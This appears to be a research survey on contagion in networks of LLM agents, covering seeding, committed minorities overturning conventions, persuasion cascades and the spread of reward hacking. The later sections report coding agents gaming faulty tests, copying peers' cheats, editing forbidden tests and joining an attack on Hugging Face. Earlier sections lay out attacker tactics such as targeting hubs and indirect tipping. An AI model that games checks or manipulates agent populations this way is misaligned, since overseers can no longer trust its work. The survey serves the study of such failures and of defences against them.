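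The greedy method also beat seeding hubs when Kempe and colleagues tested it on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. Under the linear threshold model, greedy seeds reached about 18 per cent more people than the same number of hubs. Hubs often share contacts, so a second hub may add little to the first. In an independent cascade where each joint paper gave a 10 per cent chance of transmission, the first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and further hubs added hardly anyone. With more than twelve seeds, even randomly chosen seeds reached more people than hubs.

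### When the second seed is worth more than the first

The two models are special cases, and LLM agents may follow neither. Mossel and Roch (2009) proved a more general result, conjectured by Kempe and colleagues, in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. If every agent's probability of having adopted never falls as more of its contacts adopt, and each further contact adds less to that probability than it would have added earlier, then the influence of the seeds on the whole network also has diminishing returns. The proof assumes that agents' thresholds are random and independent, and that adopters never change back.

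This means the condition can be tested on single agents. If each adopting contact has an independent 0.2 probability of convincing an agent, the first contact adds 0.2 to the probability of adoption, the second adds 0.16 and the third 0.128, so the condition holds.

It fails if one endorsing peer has no effect on an agent but two convert it. Suppose 100 agents read only P and Q, and each adopts once both of them have. Another agent reads only R and adopts once R does. The best two seeds are P and Q, which lead to 102 adopters including themselves. The first adds only itself, and the second adds 101. But the greedy method starts with R, because R adds two adopters and every other agent adds only one. Its second seed then adds only itself, so the method ends with three adopters, about 3 per cent of the best result. With 1,000 readers of P and Q, it would be 0.3 per cent.

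Kempe and colleagues showed that if all agents have known, fixed thresholds, such as one half, no fast method can guarantee any useful share of the best result on every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

The responses researchers have measured in LLM agents are often of the wrong kind. Banerjee and Moghaddas, for example, found an S-shaped response in which the first few endorsements had almost no effect. The post on gun rights is an exception for agents with three contacts, because the first sharer had most of the effect.

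The guarantee also requires that adding a seed never reduces the spread. This condition can fail if agents become suspicious when too many peers agree. In some conformity tests, models followed five peers more often than ten.

The greedy method may still work well on a particular network with S-shaped responses, but it isn't guaranteed to. A defender who tested agents one at a time would wrongly rate P and Q as harmless.

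### How populations settle on a word

Conventions are a good test case because a small group can overturn them. Researchers study them with the naming game, in which agents repeatedly meet in pairs and try to say the same word. The game has no leader and no reward for agreement across the whole population.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had LLM agents play this game. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained the choices and results of its last five meetings and an instruction to maximize its own points, but no mention that it belonged to a population. With ten letters to choose from, groups of 24 agents agreed on one within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. The oldest, Llama 2, took longer.

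The populations also favoured names that single agents did not. With no memory of earlier meetings, Llama 3.1 70B agents chose Q and M about equally often, yet all 40 populations settled on M. The preference for M appeared once agents had a history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

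Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a population held its convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always said the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to change the whole population's convention. The favoured letter, M, is the one populations chose more often when they started without a convention.

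| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The tipping point therefore varies from 2 to 67 per cent depending on both the model and the letter. For Llama 3.1, it is 42 per cent with one letter, but with another the convention collapses without any attack. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent.

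These figures are rough. Each rests on ten runs, or only three for Llama 3, whose agents also remembered three meetings instead of five. For the other models, a population had to change within 30 rounds to count, so a smaller committed group might have succeeded with more time. All four models are now old. But the letter had such a large effect that a single tipping point can't describe a population.

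### Three per cent at the hubs

In those experiments any agent could meet any other, so it made no difference which ones were committed. In October 2026, Passaro and colleagues studied the same game on networks. They could simulate up to 100,000 agents because they did not query a language model during the game. If an agent remembers at most five meetings, and both agents in a meeting choose between the same two words, it has 1,365 possible memories. An earlier study had recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each of these memories, and the simulated agents chose words with those probabilities.

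The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with eleven pairs of words such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". Passaro and colleagues tested committed agents in populations of 10,000, looking for the smallest committed share that overturned an established word in at least half of 200 runs. In one network, agents had between 4 and 100 contacts, with an average of 8.6. In another, contacts were distributed more evenly, with an average of 4.8, and few agents had many contacts.

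| Position of committed agents | Network with hubs, median | Network with hubs, mean | More even network, median | More even network, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 21.1% | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 36.6% | 15.4% | 21.3% |

Hubs were never harder to exploit than random agents, for any model, pair of words or direction of change. Comparing medians, Passaro and colleagues conclude that an attacker who targets hubs needs one sixth as many agents as one who targets random agents. Comparing means, the attacker needs a little under half as many, because some conventions were hard to overturn even from the hubs.

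Hubs probably have more influence because they interact more often. Passaro and colleagues picked a random link for each meeting, so an agent with ten times as many contacts took part in ten times as many meetings. We can therefore compare the three positions by their share of link ends. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents had 54.8 contacts on average, so they held 0.025 × 54.8 / 8.64, or about 16 per cent, of all link ends. A random 16 per cent of agents also hold about 16 per cent. The least-connected 34.9 per cent mostly had four contacts each, so they held 0.349 × 4 / 8.64, or about 16 per cent. At the median, then, the committed agents needed roughly the same share of link ends in all three positions.

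Limiting how often each agent can send messages should make hubs less valuable to an attacker, although it would also slow down coordinators that need to send many. If each agent started the same number of meetings, a hub with 54.8 contacts would take part in about 7.3 meetings per round instead of 12.7, while an agent with 4.4 contacts would take part in 1.5 instead of 1.0. The hub would then take part in about 4.9 times as many meetings as the other agent, down from about 12.6 times.

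### What a well-mixed test would miss

A test in which every agent can meet every other can't detect the weakness at the hubs. It can also overstate how robust a population is to committed agents in random positions, as the median critical shares in the next table show. In that table, the favoured word is now the one that a well-mixed population tends to choose.

| Model | Word to overturn | Four contacts each | Network with hubs | Well-mixed |
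| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Favoured | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Favoured | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Favoured | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Favoured | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For QwQ's less favoured words, a well-mixed test would give a tipping point more than three times too high for a network with four contacts per agent. One likely reason is that committed agents on a fixed network keep meeting the same contacts. If 12 per cent of agents are committed and everyone has four contacts, about 7 per cent of agents have at least two committed contacts. These agents hear the new word often enough to switch early and can then help convince their other contacts.

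But Llama's favoured words were easier to overturn in a well-mixed population than on a network, so a well-mixed test can err in either direction. Even without an attack, the network can change which word wins. Well-mixed populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" rather than "he", but populations of the same size always settled on "he" when each agent had four contacts.

The simulated agents exchanged single words and gave no reasons. They also could not identify a partner that never changed its word, so a hub's reputation neither helped nor hurt it. Real agents might trust a coordinator more than other agents, which would make it more dangerous than expected from its share of the conversation.

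### Going through a third word

Testing a convention against a single rival can also miss a weakness. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the tipping point for every pair among eight words for emotions, using four open-weight models in well-mixed populations. The tipping point depended strongly on which word was replacing the other. Among agents based on a distilled DeepSeek model, one word could replace another when 3 per cent of the population was committed to it, but the reverse change took 63 per cent.

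An attacker can use such differences to replace an established word in stages. The committed agents first promote a third word that easily displaces the established one, then promote the word the attacker wants. Fewer than 10 per cent of routes through one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change, so a given detour usually gives an attacker no advantage, but the attacker needs only one that does.

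Committed agents can switch to their target word before the population settles on the third word. In one example with Qwen agents and three available words, changing the population's word directly required 17 per cent of the population to be committed. With 14 per cent, the change succeeded if the committed agents promoted the third word for a while and then switched. If they switched too early, the old word survived, and if they switched too late, the third word took over. A real attacker might not know enough to time the switch.

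### A persuader with the most followers

The naming game rewards agents for matching each other. Agents have less reason to follow a hub when the subject is an opinion, and *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) found that a well-connected persuader doesn't always succeed. Agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed 55 policy statements on five networks copied from Twitter, with 18 to 42 members each. The most-followed agent tried to persuade the others for ten rounds, either alone or against a second persuader that argued the opposite. Every combination was run twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

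After each round, the researchers used the models' token probabilities to measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four sparser networks, between 69 and 83 per cent of agents moved at least 0.1 towards a lone persuader, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22 to 52 per cent did.

Dilution could explain this, because each agent reads a feed of limited length, and an agent that follows many others sees less of any one of them. In the fully connected teams of Abedini and colleagues, a committed agent lost influence in the same way as the team grew. But density may not be the cause, since only one of the five networks was dense, and the researchers also gave agents closer to the persuader a more favourable starting opinion.

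When two persuaders competed, average opinions ended close to the model's default stance on the topic, but individual agents were less settled. With GPT-4o, 58 per cent of them started out neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with a lone persuader. A defender who answers every persuader with an opponent might therefore keep the average near the default but leave more agents wavering. An opponent also can't restore a good outcome if the default itself is bad.

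The persuader always had the most followers, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have done worse elsewhere in the network. The findings are therefore consistent with the results for hubs in the naming game, but they show that having the most followers can give an agent much less influence in one network than in another.

### Being seen and having influence

The persuasion study also recorded which posts each agent saw. With two persuaders, each additional post an agent saw was associated with a small shift towards its author's position, for all four models. Over ten rounds, these shifts added up to 0.16 to 0.26 for the persuader in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 for the one against. Posts relayed by other agents usually had about a tenth of the effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, a relayed post against the statement had about the same effect as one directly from the persuader.

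When there was only one persuader, the number of posts an agent had seen hardly predicted whether its opinion would move in the next round. Perhaps most agents saw the persuader so often that one more post made no difference. These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary exposure independently of other factors. Still, counting how many agents read a message is not enough to measure its effect.

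Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, build this distinction into a model of opinion averaging. One table records how much each agent is exposed to every other, and a second records how much influence results. To get from the first to the second, they multiply agent *i*'s exposure to source *j* by the source's prominence in the network. This gives a score, sᵢⱼ, and the influence is

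Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / (sᵢ₁^(1/β) + … + sᵢₙ^(1/β))

The attention width, β, sets how evenly an agent spreads its attention across its sources. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 1, they have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the influence. If β is 0.3, the first source has 81 per cent and the last has 4 per cent. If β is 3, the shares are 39, 33 and 29 per cent.

When attention is narrow, almost all agents may end up following the same source. Liu and colleagues prove that the group's opinion can then contain no more information than eight independent opinions, however many agents there are. Even very wide attention doesn't fully solve the problem if some agents have many more contacts than others. In a star network with one hub and nine leaves, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones under their formula.

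Their proposed remedy is to give each source a penalty that rises with the attention it receives, which pushes readers towards less popular sources. In their experiments with LLM agents, the formula determines which peers' messages each agent is shown. The experiments can therefore test how narrow attention affects a group, but they provide little evidence about how narrowly a model attends to messages that are all in its context.

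Identifying which agents matter most requires measuring how their readers respond, which differs between models. A hub whose readers hardly respond to peers may matter less than a moderately connected agent whose readers are more receptive.

### Which agents to monitor

The first agents to watch are those that write the largest share of what other agents read. The number of messages others receive from an agent is a better guide than its number of links, because a well-connected agent that rarely writes has little chance to influence anyone. In the naming game, a small percentage of agents accounted for enough of the conversation to overturn a typical convention. Coordinators and agents that write to widely read shared files are obvious candidates.

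A defender should then check whether those readers respond. This is easy to test with LLM agents, because the defender can run the same context twice, once with an agent's message and once with a neutral replacement. The difference in what the reader does next is the message's influence in that situation. Where agents need several endorsements, the defender should also replace messages from two or three agents at once. Otherwise the test would miss pairs like P and Q, which are harmless separately but together convert 100 agents.

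Agents that pass on other agents' messages also deserve attention, even if nobody has compromised them. Their messages may not reveal that they have changed their minds. In the persuasion study, agents openly reversed their position in only 0.18 per cent of messages, although many opinions moved. Asking a separate copy of the agent for its opinion is safer, because the question doesn't enter the original agent's context.

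No published study appears to have run greedy seeding on live LLM agents. The persuasion study used live agents but chose the one with the most followers, and Passaro and colleagues ranked agents by degree. In *Bridging Visualization and Optimization* (2025), a multimodal LLM picked the seeds from a picture of a network but was not part of the population itself.

One obstacle is the number of simulations needed. To choose ten seeds from 1,000 agents, the basic greedy method compares almost 10,000 sets. Kempe and colleagues simulated each set 10,000 times, which would mean about 100 million cascades here. This is feasible with a table of measured responses like the one Baumann and Starnini built for Mistral 7B, but it would take far too many queries if the model had to be queried for every decision. A researcher could use such a table to choose the seeds, then run live cascades only from the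 chosen seeds, from the same number of hubs, and from random agents. Running each 100 times would take 300 live cascades.

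## Cheating among coding agents that see each other's work

Agents in naming games break no rule when they switch words, so these games can't show whether agents also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with coding agents that could read each other's submissions. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. A single accepted cheat often led most of the agents that saw it to cheat too, although much of the effect may come from what the cheat reveals about the check.

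### Problems with one faulty test

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

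Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, 14 of which used only GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The total of 20,111 agents counts the same agent again in each round, so the 2,292 agents in the largest experiment count as 9,167.

Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it. The higher rate therefore came from knowing how the check worked, not from working in a team.

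### One cheat is nearly enough

After the first round, the record showed each teammate's submitted code, labelled accepted or rejected. The labels depended only on the visible tests, so cheats were accepted and correct code was rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the problems rather than from the record. The cheats came from live teammates, so they would have appeared mostly on problems where agents were inclined to cheat anyway. Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats, and the table shows how many agents cheated in that setup.

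| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

In a simple contagion, each exposure has a separate chance of converting the agent. Terra's cheating rate rose from 17 to 58 per cent with one cheat visible, so that cheat converted about half of the agents that would otherwise have stayed honest. Three independent exposures should then leave about 11 per cent honest (0.83 × 0.51³), but 32 per cent stayed honest. In a complex contagion, the later cheats would add more than the first, but here they added even less than a simple contagion predicts. This pattern meets the diminishing-returns condition for greedy seeding. Perhaps some problems are harder to cheat on, and a second example of the same cheat teaches an agent little new.

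### A method and a permission

A classical model would count only how many of an agent's peers had cheated. Vaid's results suggest that an accepted cheat also gives the agent a method, in the form of working code, and a kind of permission, because it shows that cheats can pass the check.

Each of these has some effect without the other. The sentence about acceptance contained no method and mentioned no cheating peer, yet it led 44 per cent of lone agents to cheat. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as anonymous code, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who weren't shown it. Crediting the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. The style of the code also affects whether agents copy it. In another experiment, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11.

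To test how much apparent permission mattered, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled rejected. Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, so removing it from the record might work better than labelling it, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

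Vaid also used a detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity to look for a sense of permission. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label made the difference.

In *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), apparent permission also had more effect than a peer's example. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to repair software, but could pass all the tests only by editing one they had been instructed not to change. In 104 runs, agents read in their prompt that a peer had edited the test, and none did the same, whether or not the peer had got away with it. In 52 other runs, agents received a forged message that somebody in charge had authorized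 the edit, and three made it. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and most of the prompts included an explicit statement that a peer's behaviour did not create permission.

The consequences a peer faces can affect an agent as much as the peer's behavior does. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told agents how a peer company had fared with regulators. News of a fine made several models much more compliant. News that the peer had escaped an audit reduced compliance by 41 percentage points for Nemotron and 28 for Grok, with no significant effect on the other models. In a threshold model, the fined company and the one that escaped an audit would each count as one peer that broke the rules.

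### On to the next problem

An agent that has cheated once might cheat again without another agent's example. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation and left its record empty. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty.

The difference nearly disappeared (39 versus 32 per cent) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The habit was therefore mostly in the conversation, and restarting agents between tasks would remove most of it.

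The carry-over may also come partly from agents copying themselves. An agent that cheated on the first problem had its own cheat in its context as well as its teammate's. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks to test how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 agents were live. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared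 with 2 per cent for the rest.

Most of the early cheating must have started independently of the planted cheaters, although this looks like a cheat spreading outwards from one agent. Vaid's group sizes imply four such networks with 764 live agents in total, so the 11 per cent who cheated early were about 84 agents. The four planted cheaters had six neighbours each, so at most 24 agents could have seen a cheat by then. The other 60 or so, about 8 per cent of the agents without a cheating neighbour, must have started on their own.

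A follow-up experiment suggests why. When agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. An honest agent that stays silent can therefore encourage cheating, because its failure shows others that honest work does not pass.

The 2 per cent figure is also lower than the 8 per cent in that first round, so it probably includes other networks. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though a planted agent cheated in every round. For the first problem, it may be fairer to compare 44 per cent with about 8 per cent. Cheating still seems to pass between neighbours, but whether it spreads at all depends heavily on the problem.

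Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, which is the direction a simple contagion would predict, but Vaid says the design had little power to detect this difference. The two figures average 30 per cent, so they seem to come from the four networks with silent honest agents, two of each kind. The shape of the network should also matter less when cheating starts in about fifteen extra places per network, because a cheat doesn't have to travel far.

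### What warnings can do

Honest agents had much more effect when they explained themselves. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest agent had also posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 did. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating after three rounds was at 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them.

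Warnings worked much less well when the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents still cheated if the cheat was labelled accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts a cheat. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the label rather than whether the warning came before or after acceptance.

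Where the message appears may also matter. In a separate experiment, an honest agent left a note in the record explaining why it had stopped, but this hardly reduced copying (78 of 84 agents copied with the note, compared with 81 without it).

Threshold models can't represent these results, because they treat all honest contacts alike, as agents that haven't adopted the behavior. A model of these teams would need at least three kinds of agent: those that cheat, those that fail silently and those that warn others.

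### Which models copy

All five OpenAI models and two small open-weight models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its true rate of copying under these conditions is probably below 4 per cent. In a mixed team, agents like this would not pass the cheat on and could warn the others.

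This is not a general property of Anthropic's models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models on coding tasks with an easily fooled checker until they learned to fool it. They then showed these models' work to reader models without this training. The table gives results for one of the cheating models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. In one setup, the reader saw three of the cheating model's passing programs from other tasks before its first attempt. In a second, it also saw them while revising after a failure. In a third, it received a plan from the cheating model.

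| Reader | Cheats at first attempt | Cheats after failing | Cheats when following a plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 67% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 27% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 48% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 15% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 16% |

GPT-5.5 seems safe and Claude Opus 4.7 does not. Vaid's results might suggest the reverse about the two developers, but the studies don't contradict each other because they had no reader model in common. The models' ranking also changes from column to column, so no single number measures how susceptible a model is. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't implement it. This may apply to Llama, which rarely copied the Qwen-based model's code but cheated more often when it was given a plan describing what to do.

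The form of the cheat also affected how often Claude Opus 4.7 copied it. A second cheating model, based on Gemma 3 12B, used a method that looked out of place in the code, and Opus copied it 18 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the first model's method.

### When honest work dilutes the cheats

Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing code, so the trained cheater directly influenced only the first link. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats along the chain. On tasks that the models found hard, cheating continued in several chains after the trained cheater had gone.

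Their theory explains the difference with a propagation factor:

R = kθ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of programs each agent sees, θ₁ is the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ is the probability that it solves the task honestly when none of them are. If a small share x of the passing programs are cheats, an agent sees one with probability about kx and copies it with probability θ₁. Each attempt therefore adds about kxθ₁ cheats and u₀ honest solutions to the next set of passing programs, so the share of cheats becomes about Rx. Cheating grows from a small share if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

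Suppose each agent sees five programs and, when one of them is a cheat, copies it 10 per cent of the time. If agents solve 80 per cent of the tasks honestly, R is 0.63 and the cheat dies out. If they solve only 25 per cent, R is 2 and the share of cheats at first doubles at every step, even though the agents are no more willing to copy. Watts's condition for a cascade also requires one adopter to lead to more than one further adopter, but it has no term for honest successes. In Vaid's experiments, correct code could never pass, which is the most favourable situation for a cheat to spread.

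The formula assumes that θ₁ stays fixed, but it didn't in one of the most worrying cases. As a cheat passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive, and the share of cheats rose. An agent late in the chain was therefore reading a different message from the one that started it, whereas classical models assume that what spreads stays the same.

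Cheating can also become more common even if no agent is persuaded to cheat. When Hu and colleagues asked an agent to assign tasks to others based partly on their past results, several models picked the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it. If the team shares its code, the other agents will see more cheats when the cheater gets more tasks. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when told that the code had passed the tests.

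### When selection looks like contagion

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents persuaded each other. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents were told not to cheat, and they could see every accepted proof in a shared library. They had legitimately proved 37 statements when one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the other 34 accepted.

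Some agents learned the method from others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that agents figured out how the accepted cheats worked and saved the method in their own notes. One agent saw cheats go unpunished and decided that the threat in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff", which fits Vaid's idea that acceptance serves as permission.

But only 14 agents cheated, five of them after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. Of the 38 that noticed, 37 per cent cheated, a much smaller share than in Vaid's teams. Competition may have swayed some of the five, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. The objectors could not remove a false proof from the library, and they sent their complaints to an address nobody monitored.

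The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder to interpret. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active there during the attack took part in the attack. That is close to the 94 per cent in Vaid's teams, but the agents most likely to find the board were those already looking for a way to cheat, and they were usually stuck on impossible tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that agents spent much more time on the board discussing the extremely difficult tasks.

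A message board can seem to spread cheating even when it has no effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents have impossible tasks and cheat 60 per cent of the time, while the other 700 cheat 2 per cent of the time. Nothing they read changes these rates. If half of the agents with impossible tasks find the board, but only seven of the others do, 57 per cent of the agents on the board cheat, almost five times the 12 per cent of those off it. Comparing only the agents with impossible tasks would show that the board has no effect, because 60 per cent of them cheat either way. For the July incident, Wijk and colleagues report no comparable group of agents that never saw the board.

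Selection can't explain everything that happened there. The 533 agents had been using the board for hours before the attack began, and participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 after one agent showed a way in. Something they read probably changed what they did, but it may have been useful information rather than their peers' example. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning how their work would be scored, and 21 in helping the others. An AI model classified these responses, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

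Peers could also hold each other back. One agent asked the board whether it should email a stranger to request access to data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Such deference could come from training the agents share, since Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes part of it to training agents to work under an orchestrator.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) avoided the selection problem by using random assignment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They put 1,260 agents, running on seven models, in teams of three and added a fourth member that followed a script to each team. No agent could pass all its tests without cheating. When the scripted member said nothing, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated. The figure was 66.2 per cent when it announced that it had cheated and that everyone did, and 55.7 per cent when it said it had left the test failing and reported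 the problem.

A cheating peer therefore added only 3.3 percentage points, much less than in Vaid's experiments. One reason is that Ozer and colleagues found an effect only in models that were not already consistently cheating or consistently honest, so the average includes models the peer did not affect. The instructions also told every agent that its task would be accepted when all tests passed, and a similar sentence made 44 per cent of Vaid's single agents cheat. The scripted peer described its method without showing code, and only after the agents had run the tests themselves. The agents may already have known most of what they could have learned from seeing a cheat accepted.

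The scripted peer had a clearer effect on how agents justified cheating. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent claimed that cheating was normal when the peer had said so, compared with 3.4 per cent when it had stayed silent.

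## Messages that agents pass on to other agents

Other agents copied the method of Vaid's cheating agents because they could read the code, although the cheaters did not try to spread it. Some messages, like chain letters, also contain a request to pass them on. Epidemiology provides a simple test of whether such a message will die out or keep spreading, but the test assumes that the message stays the same and that its hosts are passive. AI agents can reword a message, save it in a file or recognize it as a chain letter, and each of these changes how far it spreads.

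### When a message keeps spreading

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new carriers that each carrier creates while almost no other agents have the message. The message keeps spreading if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Watts's condition for a cascade and the propagation factor of Hu and colleagues both use such a number, with the same threshold.

In a chain, each agent meets only one new agent and passes the message on with probability p. The message reaches the first new agent with probability p, the second with probability p², and so on, so the expected number of agents it reaches is

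p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

Suppose each agent that carries a message meets one new agent and passes the message on with probability p. The message then reaches an average of p/(1 − p) agents beyond the first, which is one agent if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. If each carrier meets m new agents, it passes the message to an average of R = mp of them. The message can keep spreading if R is greater than 1, which requires m to be greater than 1/p. If p is 0.5, each carrier has to meet more than two new agents.

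R has to count only new carriers. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) calculates a similar number for three agents that evaluate each other's work, but it also counts each agent's influence on itself as 1. The result is therefore above 1 whenever the agents influence each other at all, so it can't show whether a preference would spread.

### Why more links need not mean more spread

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, apply this reasoning to false claims. Suppose every agent has k contacts, a carrier exposes each of them to the claim τ times on average, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability q. Then

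R = qτk

and doubling the number of contacts doubles R. But if a carrier sends a fixed number of messages, b, and divides them evenly among its contacts, each contact receives b/k of them:

R = q · (b/k) · k = qb

The number of contacts cancels out, so with a q of 0.2 and four messages per carrier, R is 0.8 whether the carrier has five contacts or fifty. Niu and colleagues prove that this also holds in networks with hubs, as long as all agents have the same q and b and each has at least one other agent to write to.

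Epidemiologists similarly distinguish a contact process, in which an infected individual contacts one neighbour at a time, from a reactive process, in which it contacts all of them (*The influence of the network topology on epidemic spreading*, 2011). *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (2009) notes that in very large networks with extreme hubs, even a barely infectious disease can spread if infected individuals contact all their neighbours. Direct messages with a sending limit resemble the contact process. A note in a shared file is closer to the reactive process, because the writer does no extra work to reach more readers. A limit on messages would therefore do little to stop a claim from spreading through a shared file.

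The cancellation is only approximate in small groups, partly because repeated messages to the same contact can convert it only once. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with a q of two thirds. With fixed exposure per link, going from 16 to 30 contacts raised the chance of a large outbreak from 27 to 58 per cent. With a fixed budget, the chance varied between 16 and 28 per cent, although R was 1.2 for every number of contacts.

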